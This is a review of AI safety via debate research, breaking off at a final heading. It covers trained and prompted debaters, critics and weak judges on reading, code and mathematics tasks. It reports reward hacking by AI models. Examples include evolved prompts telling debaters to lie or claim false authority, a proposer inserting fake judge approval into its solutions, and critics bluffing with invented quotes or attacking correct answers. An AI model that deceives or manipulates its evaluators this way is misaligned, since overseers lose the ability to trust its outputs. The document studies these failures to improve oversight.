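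### An opponent during training

The one-turn experiment also allows a cleaner comparison between debate and double consultancy, because in both the judge sees one independently written speech for each answer. The main difference is how the speakers were trained. Debaters were rewarded by a judge that also read the other side, while consultants were rewarded by a judge that read only their own.

The judge was equally accurate with the two models at the start of this training. In the second half, it was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, and all the differences were significant except those with the final consultancy checkpoint. So although the opponent could not reply to anything, it seems to have helped mainly by changing what the model learned.

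Arnesen and colleagues suggest a reason. Some ways of persuading a judge, such as repetition or confident assertion, work equally well for right and wrong answers. A model that learns them wins more verdicts but cannot make the judge more accurate this way. An unsupported claim looks weaker next to a speech full of evidence than it does alone, so training with an opponent should reward these tricks less.

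The team's earlier results, which samarnesen reported in July 2024, are a reason for caution. In one-turn experiments with larger open models, judges were about equally accurate with debate and double consultancy (p = 0.38 for the difference), and their accuracy rose with the speakers' skill in much the same way with both. Those speakers differed in base model and best-of-N sampling as well as in training, so the trend may have reflected general ability. In the later one-turn runs, accuracy with single and ensembled consultancy also tended to rise with the consultant's skill, though not significantly (p > 0.15). So there is better evidence that debate training helps the judge than that consultancy training doesn't.

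### More quotes, and a second judge

The speeches changed in ways that fit the explanation about easy tricks. The fully trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the supervised model's. The consultant used 70% fewer quotes, although this trend was barely significant. By the end of training, 98% of what the consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The consultant still became more convincing, even though it was instructed to present new material and the judge in consultancies was instructed to trust only verified quotes.

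Adding quotations does not always add evidence. In the debate about Linda, the trained copy arguing for a lifelong marriage ends both of its speeches with a long passage about the man losing his temper and kicking the elevator door. The quote is genuine but isn't evidence of what he wants to ask her. If the judge gives some credit for any verified quote, such padding could be a mild form of judge hacking.

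To check whether the models had learned tricks that worked only on their own judge, the researchers had GPT-4o, which had no training for the task, judge the same checkpoints. The correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The consultants seem to have partly learned tricks specific to their own judge.

Here too, another possible explanation is that an untrained GPT-4o agrees with most consultants, as untrained GPT-4-Turbo did, which would blur the differences between good and bad ones. In a debate, it has to choose a side. Both judges also come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses, so a high correlation doesn't rule out tricks that work on both. The correlation shows that GPT-4o found the same debaters persuasive, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o became more accurate.

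### Limits of the result

The gain is small, and it comes from one kind of task. Arnesen and colleagues doubt that hiding a text from the judge is a good stand-in for a model reasoning better than its supervisor. A debater can become more useful on QuALITY just by finding and quoting more of the story, as this one did. Kenton's team in 2024 and Carro and colleagues in 2026 found that untrained debaters helped model judges much less on questions without a hidden text. Arnesen's team didn't test whether training would change this.

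They also warn that stronger models might learn to make arguments so long and complicated that the honest side cannot find a short reply. Researchers had already seen this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in debates between people. The model in this experiment, which accused its opponent of inventing a genuine quote, is not yet capable of such arguments, so the experiment gives no information about the problem.

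Finally, the training improved the judge's verdicts, while the 2018 proposal was meant to improve the model's own answers. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that improving the model's answers was the main thing still missing. The experimenters always gave the debater its answer, which was wrong half the time, so nothing in its training rewarded it for choosing the right one.

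## Optimising copies without changing their weights

Arnesen and colleagues needed a full training run to find out how winning debates changes a model. Researchers can also keep the weights fixed and select among prompts or sampled answers, which makes it easier to vary one thing at a time, such as the strength of the critic. A 2025 experiment selected among prompts for debates about stories hidden from the judge. In 2026, two groups instead used programming, logic and mathematics problems that the judge could read in full, and let the models choose their own answers.

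### Evolving prompts for persuasion or for truth

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* describes DebateQD, a method in which prompts compete while the model stays the same. One model, Qwen2.5, plays both debaters, the judge and a "mutator" that writes new prompts. The researchers tested it on hidden-text questions from QuALITY, using versions of the model with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

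The search starts with 35 short strategy prompts, five in each of seven families. The rationality family includes "You use data to help your argument", the authority family "You're god", and the deception family "You lie". Each generation has four steps.

1. The prompts meet in a Swiss-style tournament. In each match, both prompts argue each side and speak both first and second, and the judge's combined probabilities decide the winner.
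2. The researchers calculate ratings from the results.
3. They discard the lower-rated half of each family.
4. The mutator reads the surviving prompts and writes replacements in the same style.

Selection happened within families, so no single style could take over. As a control, the researchers kept the worst prompts instead of the best in one family, "inept persuasion". After 20 generations, they tested the 15 highest-rated strategies on new questions.

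When they selected for persuasion, each prompt had an ordinary Elo rating based on its wins. When they selected for truth, two prompts formed a team, and the team's rating came from how often the judge answered correctly after the two had debated:

probability that the judge is right = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_question − R_team)/400)),

where R_question is a rating for the difficulty of the question. A team does well if whichever copy has the wrong answer loses. Unlike an Elo rating, this one requires the correct answers.

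The main outcome was the generalisation gap, which is judge accuracy on the questions used for selection minus accuracy on new ones. A large positive gap suggests that the prompts had adapted to particular questions. Each cell below gives the gap in percentage points after selection for persuasion, then after selection for truth.

| Questions in each set | 7B model | 32B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
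| 3 | −2.3 / 11.7 | 1.5 / 3.3 | −7.1 / 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 / 4.7 | −1.9 / 0.0 | −2.3 / −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 2.5 | −0.7 / 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 / 0.2 | −0.3 / −1.9 | −0.4 / 2.8 |

Selection for persuasion gave the smaller gap in ten of the twelve conditions. The headline figure, a gap 13.94 points smaller, comes from the 7B model with three questions for selection and three for testing. With 100 questions, selection for persuasion was better by 0.6 points for the 7B model and 3.2 points for the 72B model, but selection for truth was better by 1.6 points for the 32B model.

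A small gap is also less impressive than it sounds. Prompts selected without the correct answers have little chance to overfit to them, and unoptimised prompts should have a gap near zero too. Part of the difference in gaps between the two methods arises because selection for truth often gave higher accuracy on the training questions. Accuracy on new questions matters more, and the researchers report that selection for persuasion frequently matched or beat selection for truth there. The methods also differed in more than the rating, contrary to the researchers' claim, because the mutator was instructed to produce persuasive prompts in one case and truth-seeking pairs in the other.

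As in Khan and colleagues' tournament, prompts with higher ratings made the judge more accurate. The correlation was 0.89 for the 7B model with ten questions. But this figure includes the deliberately bad prompts, which widen the range of ratings and make a high correlation easier to get.

In a run with the 7B model and 100 questions, the rationality family of prompts improved fastest, but the deception family overtook it in the last two generations. In a published example of how the deception prompts evolved, later versions instruct the debater to present itself as the leading authority and to stress an overwhelming expert consensus. Neither claim is evidence about the short story being debated. The published prompts include no request for quotes from debaters and don't mention a quote check to the judge, so bluffing may have been easier than in Khan's debates. The researchers advise against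 selecting for persuasion alone, because it can reward deception.

### Best-of-N for each player separately

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, examines how selection affects the model's own answers. Its main measure is proposer accuracy, the share of the proposer's chosen answers that are correct. Proposer accuracy can rise without the judge becoming more accurate, as long as the judge's scores favour correct answers on average.

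In the main experiment, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 were the proposer and the critic. Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model, judged whether the proposed solution was correct by answering "yes" or "no". The judge's score J was the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (coloured-grid pattern puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in the formal language Lean). The researchers chose questions that Sonnet sometimes solved but usually got wrong, to leave room for improvement.

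For each question, the proposer wrote 50 solutions and the critic wrote 50 critiques of each one. The judge scored every combination. The researchers could then calculate what would happen with any amount of selection on either side, without sampling again. If best-of-n draws n solutions at random from a pool of N, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score, the solution ranked r from the bottom has the following chance of being the one kept:

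P(r) = (r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

The first term is the chance that no drawn solution ranks above that one, and the second subtracts the chance that they all rank below it. In a pool of 50, the top solution's chance of being selected rises from 2% with n = 1 to 18% with n = 10 and 33% with n = 20.

The calculation works backwards from the critic.

1. For each solution, the same formula with the ranking reversed favours the critiques that lower J the most. The number m sets how strongly.
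2. The average of J over the critiques, weighted by these chances, becomes the solution's value.
3. The formula with n then favours the solutions with the highest values.
4. The chances of all the correct solutions add up to the proposer accuracy.

In an invented example, a wrong solution gets scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 after three critiques, the last of which exposes its error, while a correct solution gets 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. With an unoptimised critic, each solution's value is the average of its scores, 0.6 for the wrong one and 0.5 for the correct one, so the proposer is rewarded for the wrong solution. A critic that always finds its most damaging critique reduces these values to 0.1 and 0.4, so the proposer is rewarded for the correct solution. Self-play is supposed to bring this benefit. Khan and colleagues had scored each argument against a dummy reply, which cannot capture this benefit.

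### Adding a critic helped, but optimising it did not

With no critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score raised proposer accuracy by about 20 points on the grid puzzles. On the programming questions, it raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, which is a clear case of judge hacking. Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy, removing this effect. Letting the proposer write a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming questions and the puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs.

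The researchers also checked whether the extra text alone could explain the gains. They let the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the Lean proofs.

Optimising the critic with best-of-10 made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. Optimising the rebuttal made almost no difference either, and the results were similar with other debaters and judges. So nearly all of the benefit came from having an ordinary prompted critic.

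However, even with an unoptimised critic, this calculation values each solution by averaging over its whole pool of 50 critiques, which smooths out the judge's errors. A commenter who looked further into the results found that this averaging had a large effect, while giving more weight to the most damaging critiques had little effect except in programming debates with rebuttals. A developer who added only one critique per answer might therefore see a smaller gain.

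The null result for optimisation is also weak. Arcadia Alignment concedes that it could not detect a small benefit with its samples, because the estimates for stronger selection rest on fewer critiques and are noisier. On two of the tasks, accuracy was already close to its ceiling with an unoptimised critic. The researchers had also turned off Sonnet's private reasoning to save money, as the critiques and rebuttals cost about $500 per question. The critic therefore searched for flaws in text that the judge could read, and often raised several false alarms before it found a real error.

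Results for individual questions suggest that a stronger critic could matter when it can give a specific input on which the program would fail. Optimising the critic raised accuracy on five of the ten programming questions, and in these cases the better critiques gave such an input. In one problem, a token starts at the centre of a tree with N branches, each M vertices long, and keeps moving to a random neighbouring vertex. The program must calculate the expected number of moves until the token has visited every vertex. The proposer guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which gives the right answer, 20, for the sample case of N = 2 and M = 2.

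Two of the critiques tested the formula on N = 2 and M = 1, for which it gives 6. One calculated the true value as 6 and called the match accidental, which left the judge's score at 0.59. The other calculated 4, and the score fell to zero. The true value is 5, since the token reaches one end in one move, returns in a second, and needs three more on average to reach the other end. The second critique was therefore right that the formula fails on this input, but it convinced the judge with a wrong calculation.

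On another question, optimising the critic lowered accuracy. None of the critiques included an input on which the program failed, so selection could only pick the most convincing of them.

### The critic has to classify better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested when a prompted critic helps a weaker judge, but they did not optimise their debaters. They used programming problems from CodeContests+ and grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Unlike the critic at Arcadia Alignment, theirs could agree with the proposer. The consultant in their baseline also defended its own answer, so the experiment did not force any model to argue for something it thought false.

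They measured the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones. For each class,

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the answers that the judge rightly puts in the class, FP those it wrongly puts there, and FN those it wrongly leaves out. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 60.8% of the proposer's answers are correct, a judge that always says "correct" has an accuracy of 60.8%. Its F1 is 0.756 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, which gives a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

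In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added three pairings on mathematics. In all eight pairings, the proposer and the critic were copies of one model, and the judge was a smaller or older model from the same developer. The table gives the judge's macro-F1.

| Proposer and critic (same model) | Judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's first message | Full debate |
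|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Maths | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
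| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Maths | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Maths | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on three of the five code and puzzle pairings and made no significant difference on the other two. For the larger Qwen pairing, about half of the gain depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer and build its own test of the answer, and the judge sometimes invented counterexamples with faulty arithmetic. With a simpler prompt, consultancy improved and debate's lead fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

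Where debate helped, it mainly made judges less likely to accept wrong answers. The false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. If developers used the verdicts as rewards, they would reward the model less for its mistakes.

For the three successful pairings, judges who read only the critic's first message gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, so the rebuttals had little effect on the verdicts.

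A commenter objected that macro-F1 is higher for a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split, even if the judge is guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied that, by their calculation for the larger Qwen pairing on code, random judges that accepted answers as often as the real ones would differ by only about one point between debate and consultancy. Plain accuracy also rose, by 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for this Qwen pairing.

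In the mathematics pairings, much of debate's lead over consultancy arose because consultancy lowered the judge's score. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with a debate and 0.682 with a consultant, but 0.750 when it saw only the answer. Among the three pairings, debate clearly outscored the answer alone only with the larger Qwen models.

To explain the split among the first five pairings, Elasky and colleagues compared the critic and the judge as classifiers. The critic decided whether to agree with the proposer, while the judge read the answer alone. The critic had a higher macro-F1 than the judge in the three successful pairings. In the two unsuccessful ones, it scored slightly lower than the judge with gpt-oss and only 0.7 points higher with the smaller Qwen models. The debating model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage was not enough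 to make a pairing successful.

They also argue that the judge has to check the critic's claims. They reviewed samples of correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. The successful judges did so in at least 78% of the sampled verdicts in every format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. When it had a critic, it tended to summarise what the critic had written.

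But other figures suggest that even the successful judges mostly followed the critic. Their macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's score. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, the judge's recall (the share of cases it classifies correctly) fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is because the questions the critic got wrong were harder, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was "likely just rubber stamping".

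If so, a developer could get much the same result by asking the stronger model whether the answer is correct. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with another copy of the debating model, its macro-F1 was 0.801 with the answer alone, and debate raised it only to 0.837. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 also thought the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", because the critic has no incentive to win. The method works while the critic is trying to be accurate, but it doesn't test whether the judge could resist a critic that had learned to mislead it.

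The rule that the critic must classify better than the judge is plausible but is based on only five pairings. Both unsuccessful pairings used smaller open models on code, so differences in general ability could also explain the results. Elasky and colleagues still suggest measuring how well the critic and judge classify before using debate to assign rewards, which takes little work when some correct answers are available.

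### What selection cannot reach

Best-of-n can only choose among things the model already writes. If an untrained model produces some kind of argument with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n samples is

1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ n × p.

Best-of-10 can make an argument at most ten times more common. A trick that the model uses once in a million attempts would appear at most once in 100,000. Training can compound these increases because each update changes the model that produces the next samples, so six successive tenfold increases would make the same trick routine.

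Arcadia Alignment's selection also starts over on every question, so it cannot show a model learning a trick on one problem and using it on all the others. The group says reinforcement learning might select for such universal judge hacking. Evolved prompts do carry over between questions, as the deception family did, but they can only elicit skills that the fixed model already has.

Best-of-N also cannot select useful behaviour that is missing from the samples. Arcadia Alignment's claim that success with best-of-N is necessary for success with reinforcement learning therefore seems too strong. On the programming question where no critique contained a working counterexample, best-of-N could not select one, but a trained critic might learn to find one.

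## Reinforcement learning with one network in both roles

In 2026, two groups used reinforcement learning to train a single model as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics, instead of only selecting among a fixed model's outputs. Another model acted as judge, and its verdict was the reward. The judge could read the whole problem, so neither experiment relied on hiding text from it.

The smaller experiment used the open model Qwen3-30B. During training, its proposals became more accurate but its judge became less accurate, because the critic learned to persuade the judge to reject correct solutions. By contrast, in the larger experiment, Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues report that the judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic than without one, but only after they limited how much the critic could write.

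### A critic that attacked correct solutions

The Qwen experiment used the harder questions from MATH, a public dataset of competition problems. The proposer wrote a solution, the critic argued against it, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, decided whether the solution was valid. In a longer version, the proposer replied to the critique and the critic then gave a final reply. Each piece of text, including each debater's private reasoning, was limited to 768 tokens.

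The researchers chose this format partly because the alternative, in which both copies proposed a solution and argued about whose was better, produced dull debates. The copies often wrote essentially the same solution, then agreed or argued over details.

Each training step used 64 problems and eight debates per problem. For each problem and each role, the researchers subtracted the average of the eight rewards from each one. A proposal therefore became more likely if the judge preferred it to the model's other attempts at the same problem. A run of 100 steps cost about $250.

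For comparison, the researchers trained the proposer in one run without a critic and in another directly on whether its answers were correct. Accuracy on new problems rose in every case. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate reached accuracies between those of the two comparison runs, as the researchers had hoped. When another copy of Qwen3-30B was the judge, the runs were hard to tell apart, probably because this judge could recognise correct solutions almost perfectly from the start.

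The judge's verdicts still got worse. In the longer debates, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after about 50 steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution harshly, calling it incomplete or insufficient as a proof. It also learned to open by agreeing that the solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same tactics misled the Qwen judge, though more slowly and less often.

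The critic learned to hack the judge, as a debater or consultant had in earlier experiments. The rules encouraged this, since the critic's reward depended only on the judge rejecting the solution, and the critic always spoke last. The researchers suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is baseless, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time, but they had not yet tested either change.

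The results come from a single random seed, and the researchers spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the proposer alone. They also didn't do a run with an untrained critic, so the experiment can't show whether training the critic helped the proposer.

### Why proposals can improve while the judge gets worse

A judge that rejects most correct solutions can still provide useful rewards for training the proposer. Suppose the judge accepts a share a of correct solutions and a share b of wrong ones, and each acceptance earns a reward of 1. A correct solution then earns a − b more than a wrong one on average, and subtracting the average reward for the problem doesn't change this difference. The rewards therefore favor correct solutions as long as a is larger than b, even if both are small.

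Judge accuracy is a poor measure of that difference. Kenton and colleagues instead used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which treats the judge as a classifier of solutions:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts and TN the number of wrong ones it rejects. FP counts wrong solutions that it accepts, and FN correct ones that it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to correctness. If q is the share of solutions that are correct and p the share that the judge accepts, the formula can be rearranged as

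MCC = (a − b) × √( q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p)) ).

So the coefficient contains a − b, the same difference that drives the proposer's learning. The table below compares three invented judges on 100 solutions, 70 of them correct.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy | MCC | Extra reward for a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 84% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
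| Gullible | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 72% | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Harsh | 21 of 70 | 2 of 30 | 49% | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The harsh judge is wrong about half the time and would be more accurate if it accepted every solution. But it rewards correct solutions much more than wrong ones, so a proposer could keep learning from it. The gullible judge is far more accurate but gives the proposer little extra reward for being correct. The Llama judge in the Qwen experiment became harsh, which would explain why the proposals kept improving.

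### DeepMind's training setup

Kenton and colleagues used a private set of problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, half for training and half for validation. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that had previously undergone only supervised fine-tuning. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. On its own, the judge model solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The model being trained (the policy) started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

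A debate went as follows.

1. The proposer reasoned privately, then wrote a solution and a final answer.
2. The critic read the problem and the solution, reasoned privately, and wrote a critique within a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.
3. The judge read the solution and the critique and decided whether the final answer was correct. The researchers sampled this verdict eight times.
4. The proposer's reward r was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r.

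If six of the eight verdicts favoured the proposer, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The two rewards add up to one instead of zero, but this makes no strategic difference. Averaging eight verdicts makes the reward less noisy and lets it reflect how unsure the judge is.

The program trained one set of weights for both roles at once. For each problem, it chose one turn at random and generated the earlier turns once. It then sampled several versions of the chosen turn, completed the debate from each version, and updated the model only on that turn. About half of each batch therefore trained the proposer and half the critic. The procedure resembles Arnesen and colleagues' branching debates, except that here the model always debated a copy with its current weights.

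The rewards did not use the correct answers, except in one comparison run that rewarded the proposer directly for being right. As in the 2018 proposal, only the proposer's first solution matters after training, so Kenton and colleagues do not mind if the critic lies, as long as the solutions improve. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty.

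### How the proposer hacked the judge without a critic

In the baseline, the judge read only the proposer's solution. The reward rose throughout training. Accuracy on the validation problems also rose at first but soon began to fall, while the judge's MCC declined steadily. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a declining MCC.

The model had learned to write remarks from Bob and the judge into its own solutions. Its prompt described Bob as an opponent who would scrutinise the solution, but the baseline had no such opponent, so the model supplied his remarks itself. This impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them at 60%. The model also relied on unjustified shortcuts, adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000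 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One published case uses a problem in which a boss adds nine numbered letters one by one to the top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The model reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, with letter 9 always typed first. It then had an imaginary Bob confirm the logic and an imaginary judge call the argument clean, and concluded "Easy win."

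The mistake concerns letter 9. It may have been typed before lunch, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the remaining letters. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can come in any of k + 1 positions or be absent, which makes k + 2 orders. Adding these over all possible sets of remaining letters gives 704. The judge repeated the model's argument step by step and accepted 128.

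Such tricks carry over easily from one problem to the next. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the data, the model learned everything faster, including the hacking. The model trained on correct answers then did much worse on new problems than on its training problems, while the model trained on the judge's verdicts lost much less of its reward on new ones. The ability to convince this judge therefore seems to generalise better than mathematical ability. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N method could not produce this kind of universal judge hacking.

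In a preliminary experiment with no critic, the judge had to choose the better of two separate solutions to a mathematics problem. The model hacked this judge even faster than one that saw a single solution. Neither solution contained any criticism of the other, and the judge chose between them on grounds other than correctness. In the hidden-text experiments, by contrast, most of debate's benefit came from seeing a case for each answer. Asking the proposer to write short numbered steps, so that the judge could check them one at a time, also failed on the mathematics problems.

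### 45% of the gap

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy rose to a plateau instead of collapsing. Late in training, the proposer no longer produced the impersonations seen in the baseline, though it still used shortcuts and sometimes blamed the problem.

At its best, the proposer answered 74.7% of the validation problems correctly with debate and 72.6% without it. The model that trained on correct answers reached 77.3%. Using the unrounded figures, debate therefore recovered

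(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 45%

of the gap between rewards from this judge alone and rewards from the correct answers.

This percentage rests on a difference of only two points. If the figure for debate were one point lower, the share recovered would fall to about 24%. The top of the scale also comes from a single run, while the baseline had three runs and debate had four. Three of the debate runs had different word limits, and the fourth had a different prompt for the critic. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% chance that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

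They consider the plateau more important than the peak, and for practical purposes they are right. Finding the peak requires correct answers, which a developer would not have for the tasks debate is meant for. Without those answers, a developer training the baseline would see the reward climbing and have no obvious reason to stop.

But the plateau has another possible explanation. The researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate, to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. After the same number of steps, the debating proposer had therefore been trained much less to please the judge, and part of its resistance to hacking could be slower learning. The three baseline runs differed in their random seeds, and the study lists none with the lower learning rate. Slower learning would not obviously explain the higher peak, since a slower baseline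 should still pass through roughly the same accuracy on its way up. A longer baseline run at the lower rate would show how much of the plateau is due to the critic.

### What the critic learned

The critic developed two main habits. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or left unjustified, which often convinced the judge. It also complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real, which might win one or two of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and another told it never to, but training led to the same behaviour with both because the reward was the same.

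One of its successes shows what a short critique can do. The problem gives three positive numbers x, y and z and two sums of their ratios,

E = x/y + y/z + z/x and F = y/x + z/y + x/z,

which add up to 8. The task is to find the smallest possible value of E × F. The proposer set out to find the smallest possible E. The three ratios x/y, y/z and z/x have to be the roots of a certain cubic equation, and the proposer worked out when the derivative of the cubic has real roots. This gave E ≥ 3.62 or so, and the proposer used that lowest value to get an answer of about 15.86.

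The critic objected that at this value of E the cubic has only one real root, so no real x, y and z can produce it. The objection is correct. The proposer's condition is necessary but not sufficient, and the true minimum is 22√11 − 57, about 15.97. The judge worked through pages of algebra without finding this minimum, but it confirmed that the proposer's E was unattainable and rejected the solution. This is close to the result intended in the 2018 proposal, because the critic directed a weaker judge to the decisive step.

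In another case, the proposer correctly solved a problem about logarithms in a geometric sequence, and the critic objected that its treatment of a zero term was contradictory. The judge checked the algebra and found no contradiction. Both examples come from the second half of training, so the critic was still producing both sound and unsound objections then, and this judge could sometimes tell them apart.

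A self-play win rate does not show whether the players are still learning, because both may be improving at the same speed. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each proposer against critics from slightly earlier and later in training, and did the same for each critic. The proposer seemed to improve for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%. They saw no clear sign of the cycles Irving and colleagues had worried about, but they compared only checkpoints within 5% of each other, so they might have missed a slower cycle.

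To find out why the critic stopped improving so early, the researchers froze the proposer and used the correct answers to train a critic with two different rewards. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, while one rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. So the model could learn to recognise a wrong solution but had trouble persuading the judge. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have changed its initial assessment too rarely.

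This complicates the rule Elasky and colleagues proposed for prompted debates, that the critic has to classify solutions better than the judge does. That condition may be necessary, but the critic must also convince the judge. The scoring made this harder because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. A flawed argument can end in the right answer, so even after the critic exposed an error, the judge might still have to solve the problem itself.

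### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic in these debates was limited to about a paragraph. In preliminary runs without a limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem because their length swayed the judge. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed during training. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default unless something restrains the players.

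Accuracy may have collapsed because the critic won too often. If the critic wins whatever the proposer writes, a and b are both close to zero. A correct solution then earns hardly more reward than a wrong one, so the proposer has almost nothing to learn from. An unfair critic can still be useful, like the one that faced the harsh judge in the table, but not if it wins every time.

The word limit applied only to the text the judge saw. The critic could reason privately at any length, so it could check a solution carefully before summing up its objection. Critiques over the limit lost reward in proportion to the excess. Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words had similar accuracy, but at 150 the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated.

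Khan and colleagues had also capped the length of arguments, but both of their debaters had the same allowance, so the limit mainly kept length from distorting the ratings. In DeepMind's debates, only the critique had a word limit. This handicaps the player who moves second and can tailor an attack to a solution that is already fixed.

A 150-word limit keeps the critic from fully explaining some errors. A model good enough to make only subtle mistakes would presumably need longer critiques, but by then its critic would also be better at filling them with persuasive nonsense. Developers also need a way to choose the limit. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could see that accuracy collapsed without a limit. A developer working on a task without known answers might notice only that the critic was winning nearly every debate, though that would at least be a warning sign.

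Even with the limit, the critic did not write in the style the team wanted. In their post, they describe critiques in bold and capital letters that demand a verdict against a supposedly catastrophic flaw, and they acknowledge that this looks like judge hacking. The study's title is therefore accurate only for the proposer, because debate reduced the proposer's hacking of the judge, while the critic kept trying to hack it with somewhat less success.

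### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

The researchers made the judge weaker by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve a problem by itself. Without a critic, the proposer quickly hacked this judge. A critique slowed the decline in MCC, and a rebuttal by the proposer slowed it further. Accuracy on the validation problems was also lowest without a critic and highest with both a critique and a rebuttal.

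With the rebuttal, the proposer became nearly as accurate under the weakened judge as it had under the normal judge with only a critique. The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's but declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at first. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal did not help.

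This is one of the few results in which a later turn made a clear difference. Rebuttals added almost nothing to the judge's accuracy in Arnesen's trained debates or in the prompted debates by Elasky and colleagues. In DeepMind's runs, the benefit depended on a judge that could not check the mathematics and a critic that exploited this. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. When only a critique was allowed, the critic easily swayed the judge.

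The proposer's rebuttals also contained words in all capitals and accusations against the critic, but the judge paid more attention to mathematical details when it had the rebuttals. In one published debate, the critic urged the judge to look closely at the proposer's calculation of a derivative but did not name an error. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, which it was, and the judge accepted the solution. It is unclear from the transcript whether the judge would have rejected the solution without the reply.

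The longer debates in the Qwen experiment also included a rebuttal, but the critic then spoke again, and the judge's performance deteriorated badly. A rebuttal may help only if it comes last. No one has yet compared debates that end with the rebuttal to debates that end with the critic, using the same models and judge.

### Why the two experiments disagree about judge hacking

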